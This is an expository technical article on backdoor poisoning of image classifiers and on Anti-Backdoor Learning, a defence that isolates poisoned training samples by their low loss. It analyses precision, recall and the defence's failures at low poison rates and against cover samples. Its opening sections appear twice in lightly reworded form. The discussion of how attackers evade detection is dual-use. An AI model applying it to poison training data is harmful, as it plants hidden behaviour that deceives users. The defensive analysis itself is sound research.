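# When training loss fails to separate poisoned samples from clean ones

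## How training loss is used to isolate poisoned samples

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an answer chosen by the attacker, called the *target class*, whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, distinguish attackers who control the whole training process and hand over a finished model from attackers who can only alter part of the data that someone else will train on. The second kind of attack is a realistic worry because people who train large networks often get their data from third parties, as Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

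CIFAR-10 is a standard image dataset with 50,000 colour training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes. An attacker can poison it by stamping a small black-and-white grid in the same place on 5,000 of the photographs and changing their labels to class 0, aeroplane. A classifier trained on the whole set still recognises most frogs as frogs, but it classifies a frog with the grid on it as an aeroplane. This attack is called BadNets, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the canonical example.

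The 5,000 altered images are *poisoned samples* and the other 45,000 are clean. The *poison rate* is the poisoned share of the whole training set, here 10%. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, and *clean accuracy* is its accuracy on test images without a trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small network with no defence, attacked with BadNets at a 10% poison rate, had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.43%. The same network reached 89.12% clean accuracy when trained on clean data, so only someone with a clean model for comparison could see the drop.

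BadNets is a *dirty-label* attack because the frogs now have the wrong label. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

A defender can look for poisoned samples before training, intervene while the model trains, or try to repair the model afterwards. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 27 defences this way and places Anti-Backdoor Learning, introduced by Li and colleagues, among those that act during training. The method is meant for a defender who controls the training run but does not know whether an attacker altered any samples, how many, or which ones. Such a defender can still observe how quickly the model learns each sample.

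### Why models usually learn the trigger first

Training loss measures how well a network's prediction for a sample matches that sample's label. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class roughly equal probability, so a typical sample's loss starts at about 2.3. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, and a loss near zero means a probability near 100%. Each pass through the data is an *epoch*, and over many epochs, training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

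A network learns clean images slowly. To label frogs correctly, it has to find features shared by frogs of different colours, in different poses and against different backgrounds. The poisoned images all contain the same grid and have the same label, so the network can learn to give them all that label just by detecting the grid.

Li and colleagues also argue that attackers need networks to learn the trigger quickly. A trigger that is hard to learn would produce a weak backdoor or force the attacker to poison more of the data, and attackers want to poison as little as possible. On this view, stronger attacks are easier to detect. I think this is right for attackers who want the strongest backdoor, but it doesn't cover those who would accept a somewhat weaker one to stay hidden.

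## How training loss is used to isolate poisoned samples

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer of the attacker's choosing, called the *target class*, whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. The model behaves normally on other inputs. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who control the whole training process and hand over a finished model from attackers who can only alter part of the data that someone else trains on. The second kind of attack is a realistic worry because people who train large networks often take their data from third parties (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*).

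The standard CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes. An attacker picks 5,000 of them, stamps a small black-and-white grid in the same place on each, and changes their labels to class 0, aeroplane. An image classifier trained on the whole set still recognises most frogs, but it classifies a frog with the grid on it as an aeroplane. This attack is called BadNets, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat it as the canonical example in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

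The 5,000 altered images are *poisoned samples* and the other 45,000 are clean, so the *poison rate*, measured over the whole training set, is 10%. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the trained model assigns to the target class, and *clean accuracy* is its accuracy on test images without a trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran BadNets at a 10% poison rate against a small network with no defence. The attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 85.43%. The same network reached 89.12% clean accuracy when trained on untouched data, so the damage was visible only by comparison with a clean model.

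BadNets is a *dirty-label* attack because the frogs now have the wrong label. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

A defender can look for poisoned samples before training, intervene while the model trains, or try to repair the model afterwards. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 27 defences this way and puts Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues introduced, among those that act during training. This method suits a defender who controls the training run but does not know how many samples the attacker altered, which ones, or whether there was an attacker at all. Such a defender can still observe how quickly the model learns each sample.

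### Why models usually learn the trigger first

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the usual training loss for a sample, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that sample's own label. With ten classes, an untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so a typical sample's loss starts at about 2.3. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, and a loss near zero means it is nearly certain of the label. Training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the data, called *epochs*, to lower the average loss.

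A network learns clean images slowly. To label frogs correctly, for example, it has to find features shared by frogs of different colours, in different poses and against different backgrounds. The poisoned images all contain the same grid and have the same label, so the network can classify every one of them just by detecting the grid.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that attackers need triggers that networks learn quickly. A trigger that is hard to learn would produce a weak backdoor or force the attacker to poison more of the data, and attackers want to poison as little as possible. On this view, stronger attacks are easier to detect. The argument does not cover attackers who would accept a somewhat weaker backdoor to stay hidden. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) raises a similar objection, that under some attacks the poisoned samples do not reliably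 reach a low loss early in training. Its example is an attacker who adds *cover samples*, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels and so weaken the link between trigger and target class.

The 2021 paper's evidence for early learning comes from nine attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, trained a small network (WideResNet-16-1) in the ordinary way but without data augmentation, and compared the average loss of the poisoned samples with that of the clean ones. The poisoned average fell faster over the first few epochs in all nine cases. It was almost zero after two epochs for six of the attacks, and fell more slowly than that for the other three (SIG, FC and LBA).

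| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate with no defence | Average poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small grid | 100% | yes |
| Trojan | reversed watermark | 100% | yes |
| Blend | random-pixel pattern mixed into the image | 100% | yes |
| Dynamic | pattern that a generator network makes for each image | 100% | yes |
| CL | grid plus adversarial noise | 99.83% | yes |
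| DFST | image style from a generator network | 99.76% | yes |
| SIG | sinusoidal stripes | 99.46% | no |
| LBA | optimised pattern | 99.13% | no |
| FC | optimised pattern | 88.52% | no |

The ordering fits the claim that stronger attacks are learned faster, since the three slow attacks also have the three lowest success rates. The support is weak, though, because eight of the nine attacks succeed more than 99% of the time. SIG and LBA are learned slowly but are practically as strong as the rest, so an attack can evidently be slower to learn with little loss in success rate.

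### The Anti-Backdoor Learning procedure

Li and colleagues rejected the simpler method of training for five epochs, deleting the samples with the lowest loss and starting again. Some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point and would survive the deletion, and the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting longer does not help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too. Their procedure instead widens the difference in loss between the two groups during training, picks out a small number of suspects, and uses them to remove the backdoor from the model. It takes 100 epochs by default.

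**Epochs 1 to 20: local gradient ascent.** The defender trains on all the data, but replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x,y)-\gamma)\cdot \ell(x,y)\big]$$

where D is the whole training set, the 𝔼 stands for an average over it, and γ (gamma) is a fixed threshold, 0.5 in all the main experiments. The sign is +1 when a sample's loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below.

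Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned frog starts at a loss of 2.3. The sign is +1, so the frog trains normally. Partway through the first epoch its loss is 0.9, meaning that the network already assigns 41% probability to "aeroplane", and the sign is still +1. When the loss drops to 0.3, ℓ − γ is −0.2, so the sign flips and the frog contributes −0.3 to the total. Training still minimises the total, which now means raising the frog's loss. Once that loss passes 0.5, the sign flips back and normal training resumes. A clean frog might have a loss of 1.4 at this stage, so it would still be training normally.

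The rule pushes every sample's loss back towards 0.5, which could be expected to leave the poisoned and clean samples too close together to rank. Li and colleagues argue that the poisoned losses fall so much faster that they drop below the threshold anyway. The effect on clean samples probably matters at least as much, because the rule keeps the clean loss from converging. Without it, the clean loss keeps falling and overlaps with the poisoned loss. The formula guarantees neither effect, so the case for the rule has to be experimental.

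The loss threshold gamma must be low enough for the network to learn its proper task, but high enough to hold the clean samples back so that they can be separated from the poisoned ones. Li and colleagues chose 0.5 because the poisoned samples in most attacks easily reach a loss below it. Higher values also worked in their tests on BadNets.

Li and colleagues also tried the older flooding loss, which replaces ℓ with |ℓ − b| + b for a fixed level b. Above b this equals ℓ, and below b it equals 2b − ℓ, which differs from the local gradient ascent formula only by a constant. The two losses therefore have the same gradient when the defender applies them to individual samples with the same threshold. They reported similar results for both against four attacks, with local gradient ascent mildly better on Blend and Dynamic. Since the gradients match, that small advantage must come from how they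 applied the losses, or from chance.

At the end of epoch 20, the defender computes the loss of every training sample and puts the 1% with the lowest loss into an *isolated set*. This percentage is the *isolation rate*. Because the defender selects samples by rank, the isolated set for CIFAR-10 has 500 images whether the data contain 5,000 poisoned images or none. Li and colleagues assume that the isolation rate is much smaller than the poison rate, so there are more than enough poisoned samples to fill the set.

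The timing is somewhat flexible. Li and colleagues also switched stages after 10, 30 and 40 epochs, and the final success rate of the BadNets attack stayed between 1.12% and 4.05%. Timing mattered more for the Dynamic attack, which had a success rate of 25.33% with a switch at epoch 10 and 18.46% at epoch 20.

From epoch 21 to epoch 80, the defender trains the network with the normal loss on the full dataset, including the 500 suspects and the 4,500 poisoned images that isolation missed. This is because the first stage deliberately keeps the network from fitting the clean data, so the network is not yet very accurate. Random crops, flips and blanked-out patches, which improve accuracy, are used only in this stage. Li and colleagues' main formula goes straight from isolation to unlearning at epoch 20, and the 60 epochs in between appear only in their implementation details.

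**Epochs 81 to 100: unlearning.** The loss for the last stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_b}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where D̂_b is the isolated set and D̂_c is everything else. GGA stands for global gradient ascent, because this time no threshold stops the rise. Minimising the first average keeps the network accurate on the bulk of the data, and minimising minus the second raises the loss on the suspects. For a frog with a grid and the label "aeroplane", a higher loss means that the network must stop answering "aeroplane" when it sees the grid. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is 0.0001 here, against 0.1 in the first stage.

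Averaging the loss separately over the isolated and remaining samples gives the isolated ones much more influence. Each isolated sample counts for 1/500 of its average and each remaining sample for 1/49,500, so an isolated sample has 99 times the weight of a remaining one. This is why 500 isolated samples can outweigh the 4,500 poisoned ones in D̂_c, which still train the network to classify images with the grid as aeroplanes. Those 4,500 make up only one eleventh of the average over D̂_c, so if the network treats all triggered images alike, the push to forget the trigger is about eleven times as strong as the push to keep it. Any clean image in the isolated set also gets 99 times the normal weight, and it pushes the network away from that image's correct label.

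In the 2021 experiments, this cut the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 3.04%, with clean accuracy at 86.11%. Across ten attacks (the nine above and one more), the average success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%.

Later users of Anti-Backdoor Learning have not always run the same procedure. The documentation for BackdoorBench's separate implementation, *defense.abl*, describes the same core of pre-training, isolating low-loss data and unlearning, but the middle stage is optional and the user can choose between local gradient ascent and flooding. The user can also adjust the isolation rate, the threshold and the length of each stage. Two published results for the method may therefore come from quite different settings.

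### What the method needs

This works only if the isolated set is enough to undo the backdoor and the samples with the lowest losses are the poisoned ones.

How many poisoned samples a defender needs to isolate depends on what they do with the isolated set. Li and colleagues compared unlearning with deleting the 500 isolated images and retraining from scratch. Against BadNets at a 10% poison rate, retraining left the attack success rate at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned images were still in the data. Deletion has to remove nearly all the poisoned images to help, since four of the six attacks they tested at low poison rates came close to 100% success with 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 250 images. A defender who deleted 4,750 of the 5,000 poisoned images could still end up with a working backdoor. When they isolated 20% of the data instead of 1%, retraining reduced the success rate to 11.21%,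 but this meant discarding 10,000 images, at least half of which were clean.

Unlearning needs far fewer poisoned samples because they all share a trigger that points to a single class, so a network that forgets the link on 500 images tends to forget it on the rest. Li and colleagues found the limit of this approach when they kept isolation at 1% and raised the poison rate to 70%.

The loss curves for the nine attacks are weaker evidence than they seem that the poisoned samples have the lowest losses, because the curves show averages and isolation ranks individual samples. Cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so a poisoned average close to zero means that most poisoned samples have low losses. For example, if the average is 0.05, at most one poisoned sample in ten can have a loss above 0.5. But the clean average does not rule out a small group of clean images with even lower losses. Suppose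 that 450 of the 45,000 clean images (1%) had losses below every poisoned loss. They would take 450 of the 500 places in the isolated set. Yet if the other clean images averaged 1.5, those 450 would lower the clean average by only about 0.015, too little to notice on a plot.

Zhao and Wressnegger trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with Blend at 10% poison and found that some clean samples had losses similar to those of poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold could split the data precisely. They used reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to one minus the probability on the label. It ranks a given model's samples in the same order as cross-entropy, since both losses fall as that probability rises. Most of the low-loss samples were still poisoned. Their defence starts from the half of the data with the lowest loss and refines it over repeated rounds of training. It borrows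 local gradient ascent, with gamma at 0.01, to keep the network from fitting the clean samples still in that half.

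## Calculating precision and recall for an isolated set

We can judge a loss ranking by how many poisoned and clean images end up in the isolated set. *Precision* is the fraction of images in the isolated set that are poisoned. *Recall*, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the fraction of all poisoned training images that are in the isolated set. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of all clean training images that are in the isolated set.

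Li and colleagues measured precision for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, isolating 1% of the images after 20 epochs. When they trained without local gradient ascent, precision was 26%, which gives these counts:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 130 | 370 | 500 |
| Not isolated | 4,870 | 44,630 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

Recall was therefore 130 out of 5,000, or 2.6%, and the false positive rate was 370 out of 45,000, or 0.8%. With local gradient ascent and a threshold of 0.5 or higher, precision rose to 100%. Recall rose to 10%, the maximum possible when 500 images are isolated and 5,000 are poisoned. The same change raised precision from 21% to 100% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset.

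Of the two, precision matters more for unlearning, and recall matters more for deleting the isolated set and retraining.

### How the isolation rate limits precision and recall

Let N be the number of training images, r the poison rate and p the isolation rate. The isolated set has pN images and the attacker poisoned rN. The number of poisoned images in the isolated set cannot be larger than either of these, so

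$$\text{precision} \le \min\left(1, \frac{r}{p}\right), \qquad \text{recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{r}\right)$$

These limits hold even for a perfect ranking, in which every poisoned image has a lower loss than every clean one. For CIFAR-10 they are:

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Highest precision, p = 1% | Highest recall, p = 1% | Highest precision, p = 5% | Highest recall, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
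| 0.3% | 150 | 30% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 10% |
| 70% | 35,000 | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 7.1% |

Precision and recall can both reach 100% only when p equals r, and the defender does not know r. If p is too high, the isolated set has to include clean images. A defender who isolates 5% of the data when the poison rate is 1% takes at least 2,000 clean images, even if the set includes all 500 poisoned ones. That is a false positive rate of at least 4%. If p is too low, most of the poisoned images stay in the training data. The top row of the table is a realistic case, since *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that BadNets succeeded more than 95% of the time at a 0.3% poison rate on data with unequal class sizes.

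A good ranking can also produce low precision. Zhao and Wressnegger tested DBD, a defence that keeps half of the training set as clean and treats the other half as suspect, so its precision cannot exceed 20% at a 10% poison rate. For BadNets on the small WideResNet-16-1 network, they measured a precision of 18.19%, far below Anti-Backdoor Learning's 100%. But the suspect half contained 90.96% of the poisoned images, which is its recall.

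### What a random selection would achieve

If the defender picked the isolated set at random, every image, poisoned or clean, would have probability p of being in it. Recall and the false positive rate would both be about p, and precision would be about r. In the BadNets example, a random 500 images would include about 50 poisoned ones. Ranking by loss without local gradient ascent found 130, which is 2.6 times as many.

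Precision and recall always give the same multiple of chance. The number of poisoned images in the isolated set equals precision × pN and also recall × rN, so

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{r} = \frac{\text{recall}}{p}$$

This means that recall is below p exactly when precision is below r. Many papers publish recall and the false positive rate without giving p, but the comparison is still possible, because p is a weighted average of the two:

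$$p = r\cdot\text{recall} + (1-r)\cdot\text{false positive rate}$$

An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so recall is below p whenever it is below the false positive rate.

An uninformative ranking would give a recall close to p. Recall far below p means that poisoned images are less likely than clean ones to be among the suspects, so the ranking is inverted at that cut-off. DBD has this problem with the Dynamic attack. Zhao and Wressnegger measured a recall of 21.94% on WideResNet-16-1 with 5,000 poisoned images. Bad luck cannot explain this result, because a random half of the data would almost always include between 48% and 52% of the poisoned images. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) reports 21.48% for DBD against the same attack, with a larger network and a 5% poison rate.

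DBD treats poisoned images as if they were mislabelled, so it flags the images that fit their labels worst, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning flags those that fit best. A recall of 22% for DBD therefore means that it kept most of the poisoned images as clean because they fitted their labels well, as Li and colleagues would expect. In Zhao and Wressnegger's test, the half that DBD kept was 15.61% poisoned, up from 10% in the full dataset.

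Isolating more data is reasonable when the ranking is noisy, since each extra batch of suspects still contains some poisoned images, but it works poorly when the ranking is inverted. The extra images are then mostly clean until the cut-off reaches the poisoned ones.

With few poisoned images, it can be hard to tell whether a ranking is inverted. Lin and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had twice as many images as each of the others. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, recall was 0.0% and the false positive rate was 0.5%. If the attacker had poisoned 100 images, zero recall would be unremarkable, because a random selection of 0.5% of the data would miss all of them about 61% of the time. With 2,000 poisoned images, a random selection of that size would almost never miss them all.

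### Converting published rates into precision

Recall and the false positive rate have different denominators, so neither shows directly how much of the isolated set is poisoned. Putting both back into counts gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\cdot r}{\text{recall}\cdot r + \text{false positive rate}\cdot(1-r)}$$

Chen and colleagues re-ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and published its recall and false positive rate for several attacks. The poison rate was 5%, so there were 2,500 poisoned and 47,500 clean images. For the Trojan attack, recall was 88.44%, which is 2,211 poisoned images, and the false positive rate was 2.18%, which is about 1,036 clean ones. Precision was therefore 2,211 out of 3,247, or about 68%. The same calculation for all five of the dirty-label attacks in their comparison gives:

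| Attack | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned images isolated | Clean images isolated | Precision | Implied isolation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.76% | 0.68% | 2,369 | 323 | 88% | 5.4% |
| Blend | 87.68% | 0.64% | 2,192 | 304 | 88% | 5.0% |
| Refool (reflections as trigger) | 87.48% | 0.65% | 2,187 | 309 | 88% | 5.0% |
| Dynamic | 93.00% | 1.42% | 2,325 | 675 | 78% | 6.0% |
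| Trojan | 88.44% | 2.18% | 2,211 | 1,036 | 68% | 6.5% |

About a third of the isolated set is clean, even with a false positive rate of only 2.18%, because there are 19 clean images for every poisoned one. Precision drops as poisoned images become rarer. If the Trojan rates stayed the same at a 1% poison rate, the isolated set would have 442 poisoned images and 1,079 clean ones, and precision would be 29%.

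Recall alone is even less informative. Chen and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. Against Refool, its recall was 86.96%, almost the same as Anti-Backdoor Learning's. But it also flagged 86.83% of the clean images, so its precision was 5%, no better than picking images at random.

### Why 88% does not contradict 100%

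Li and colleagues reported 100% precision for BadNets and the re-run implies 88%, but the isolated sets differ greatly in size. With 2,500 poisoned images, a 1% isolated set (500 images) could reach a recall of at most 20%. Chen and colleagues' recall for BadNets was 94.76%, so their set must have been much larger, about 2,692 images according to the table. If the 500 with the lowest loss were all poisoned, which is possible, the other 2,192 would include 1,869 poisoned images and 323 clean ones, a precision of 85%. Precision usually falls further down the ranking because the clearest cases come first.

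The re-run does not confirm the 100% figure either. The published rates cover the whole isolated set and don't show the order inside it, so all 323 clean images could in principle be among the lowest 500. The poison rate and the network also differ between the two experiments.

It is unclear why the isolated sets had these sizes. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that they used the open-source code for Anti-Backdoor Learning, but neither the paper nor the appendix gives an isolation rate or a loss threshold for these runs. For Blend and Refool, the isolated set is almost exactly as large as the number of poisoned images. They may have set the isolation rate to match the poison rate, which a real defender could not do. This doesn't explain the larger sets for Dynamic and Trojan, so they may have used a different cut-off for each attack. Either way, the recall figures reflect a generous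 cut-off, and a defender using the default isolation rate of 1% should not expect recall this high.

### Checking the poison rate first

The conversion depends on an accurate value of r, and papers are not always consistent about r, especially for clean-label attacks. Chen and colleagues list a poison rate of 8%, which would be 4,000 images, for SIG and CL, the two clean-label attacks in their comparison. But they report a recall of 38.36% for DBD against SIG, which is exactly 959 out of 2,500. No whole number of images out of 4,000 rounds to that percentage, so the SIG test probably used 5% as well. For Anti-Backdoor Learning against SIG, the choice between 5% and 8% changes precision only from 91% to 94%.

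The error can be larger. Zhao and Wressnegger say their CL attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned half of the target class, which is 2,500 images or 5% of the training set. DBD marks half the data and had 50.46% recall against this attack, so its precision should be about 5.05%. They report 10.09%, which would be correct for a 10% poison rate. Either the attack poisoned twice as many images as they describe, or the precision figure is twice what it should be.

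Some papers also define the poison rate differently. In part of its evaluation, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a 50% rate under this definition is 5% of the training set. Using 50% in the formula would greatly overstate precision.

Cover samples cause a similar problem with the false positive rate. In the same paper's tests, the WaNet attack, which warps images slightly, creates cover samples by adding its trigger to an extra 20% of the training images without changing their labels. At a 50% poison rate on CIFAR-10, this would leave 25,000 poisoned images, 10,000 cover samples and 15,000 untouched images. If the isolated set included 300 untouched images and no cover samples, the false positive rate would be 2% counting only the untouched images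 as clean, but 1.2% counting the cover samples as clean too.

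## When poisoned samples are few or weakly learned

Anti-Backdoor Learning ranks the training samples by loss after 10 or 20 epochs, so it works only if the network has learned the trigger by then. If the attacker poisons very few images, or uses a trigger that the network learns slowly, the poisoned images may not have the lowest losses at that point, even though the finished model can have a working backdoor.

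### Why a lower poison rate delays the trigger

Networks train on small batches of images, often 128 at a time. For each batch, the training algorithm works out how every weight should change to lower each image's loss (the gradient) and applies the average. If the poison rate is r, the average update is

$$g = (1-r)\,g_{\text{clean}} + r\,g_{\text{poisoned}}$$

At a 5% poison rate, a batch of 128 images contains 6.4 poisoned images on average. At 0.3%, it contains 0.4 on average, and about two-thirds of batches contain none.

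| Poison rate | Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Average per batch of 128 | Batches with no poisoned image | Epochs until the network has trained on 10,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.8 | almost none | 2 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 500 | 1.3 | 28% | 20 |
| 0.3% | 150 | 0.4 | 68% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.1 | 88% | 200 |

The last column is a rough guide to the delay. In the 2021 experiments, the average loss of the BadNets images at a 10% poison rate was almost zero after two epochs, by which time the network had trained on 10,000 poisoned images, counting repeats. If it always took that many, ranking samples at epoch 10 or 20 would be late enough at a 5% poison rate, borderline at 1% and far too early at 0.3%. The true number is probably lower, since the ranking can work before the loss is near zero, and it must depend on the network and the learning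 rate. Still, the delay clearly grows as the poison rate falls. Li and colleagues plotted the loss for BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10%, and the poisoned loss fell faster at each higher rate.

Dirty-label attacks probably cause a further problem, because a poisoned image can spend the early epochs near the top of the loss ranking. Until the network has learned the trigger, a frog with a grid and the label "aeroplane" is just a mislabelled frog. As the network gets better at recognising frogs, it gives that label less probability. If it gives "aeroplane" 1%, the loss is 4.6, twice what it was before training started. The image's loss then has to fall below that of most clean images before it ranks among the lowest.

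The same formula shows why the backdoor forms anyway. Once the network fits most of the clean images, their gradients are small, and the poisoned images are among the few that still have a high loss. The poisoned term then makes up a larger part of each update even though r has not changed. The network learns the trigger late, as it would any other group of hard samples, and the delay can't be detected from the finished model.

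### Recall at a 0.3% poison rate

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues tested the loss ranking at poison rates of 5% and 0.3%. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs, isolated the 5% of images with the lowest loss, trained on the other 95% for 180 epochs, and spent 10 epochs unlearning the isolated images. One of their attacks, a patch attack in the style of BadNets, puts a 6-by-6-pixel pattern in the bottom right corner of an image and changes its label. Another, AdapBlend, changes labels and adds cover samples.

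The table gives recall, then the false positive rate, for three defences that rely on the network learning poisoned samples first. The top row shows how often each attack succeeded against an undefended model.

| | Patch, 5% poison | Patch, 0.3% poison | Cover samples, 5% poison | Cover samples, 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 100% | 99% | 82% | 51% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 95% / 1% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 5% |
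| PIPD | 95% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| ASD | 100% / 47% | 12% / 50% | 39% / 51% | 33% / 50% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning's recall against the patch attack dropped from 95% to 2%, while the attack hardly weakened. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, there are 150 poisoned images, so 2% recall means that the isolated set of 2,500 included about 3 of them. The other 147 or so stayed in the data for the 180 epochs of main training. A random 2,500 images would have included 7 or 8 on average, so the ranking did worse than chance, though not conclusively, since a random selection would include 3 or fewer about 5% of the time.

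The 95% figure also flatters the method a little, because the isolation rate happened to equal the poison rate.

Guo and colleagues also measured how well the losses separated the two groups over the whole ranking, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means no separation. For the patch attack, the AUC was lower at 0.3% than at 5% but still above 0.5, even though recall was below chance. The poisoned images may have had lower losses than most clean images, while a few thousand easy clean images had lower losses still. Isolation selects only the images with the lowest losses, so it can miss poisoned images that rank below most clean ones.

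Chen and colleagues' method, PIPD, starts with the set of samples isolated by Anti-Backdoor Learning and refines it over eight rounds using the network's internal activations. In their main experiments, which used a 5% poison rate for dirty-label attacks, the refinement removed many false positives. At a 0.3% poison rate, the set started with about 3 poisoned images and ended with none.

ASD did worse than chance, even though it starts with ten known-clean images per class. It adds images with low losses to this clean pool, then uses a second model to tell hard clean images from poisoned ones. It flags about half of the data, so a random split would catch about 75 of the 150 poisoned images. ASD caught 18 and left the other 132 in the half it treated as clean.

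### The 2021 test at 1% poison

In the original paper, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and isolated 1%, and the defence worked at least as well as it had at a 10% poison rate.

| Attack | Attack success at 1% poison, no defence | After Anti-Backdoor Learning, 1% poison | After Anti-Backdoor Learning, 10% poison | Clean accuracy after defence, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.52% | 3.01% | 3.04% | 88.13% |
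| Trojan | 97.11% | 3.16% | 3.81% | 87.56% |
| Blend | 99.48% | 8.58% | 16.23% | 84.43% |
| Dynamic | 99.87% | 13.36% | 18.46% | 85.09% |

The paper gives no precision or recall for these runs, and a precision well short of 100% could plausibly have produced these numbers. In the unlearning stage, an isolated image has 99 times the weight of any image outside the isolated set. Suppose that only 50 of the 500 isolated images were poisoned. Those 50 would make up 10% of the isolated average, and the 450 poisoned images that isolation missed would make up 0.9% of the average over the remaining data, so the push to forget the trigger would be 11 times as strong as the push to keep it. The ratio is the same at a 10% poison rate with a pure isolated set, where the defence worked. Both pushes would be ten times smaller here, however, so the outcome might differ.

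Clean accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because a mostly clean isolated set would not have lowered it much. When Li and colleagues ran the method on unpoisoned data, all 500 isolated images were clean, and accuracy was still 88.41%, compared with 89.12% for ordinary training.

The 2021 and 2025 tests differ in almost every setting:

| | 2021 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 1% (500 images) | 0.3% (150 images) |
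| Isolation rate | 1% | 5% |
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | ResNet-18 |
| Learning rate before isolation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Epochs before isolation | 20 | 10 |
| Loss threshold (gamma) | 0.5 | none given |
| Augmentation before isolation | none | not described |

The isolation rate cannot explain the lower recall in 2025, because a larger isolated set includes everything that a smaller one from the same ranking would. Each of the other differences could contribute. By the time the samples were ranked, the 2021 network had trained on 10,000 poisoned images, counting repeats, and the 2025 network on 1,500. The 2021 learning rate was also ten times higher, so each batch moved the weights further. ResNet-18 is a larger network that reaches about 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it may fit easy clean images sooner and fill the bottom of the ranking with them. The loss threshold is meant to prevent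 this. Guo and colleagues don't mention one, although they say their settings follow the method's official code.

I think the poison rate and the short first stage matter most, but I am inferring this from the mechanism. Testing it would require running the 2021 settings at 0.3%, or the 2025 settings at 1%, and reporting recall. The closest test used a clean-label attack, *Narcissus* (2022), on the 2021 network at a 0.5% poison rate. Isolating 1% of the samples caught 3 of the 250 poisoned images, about as many as chance would give.

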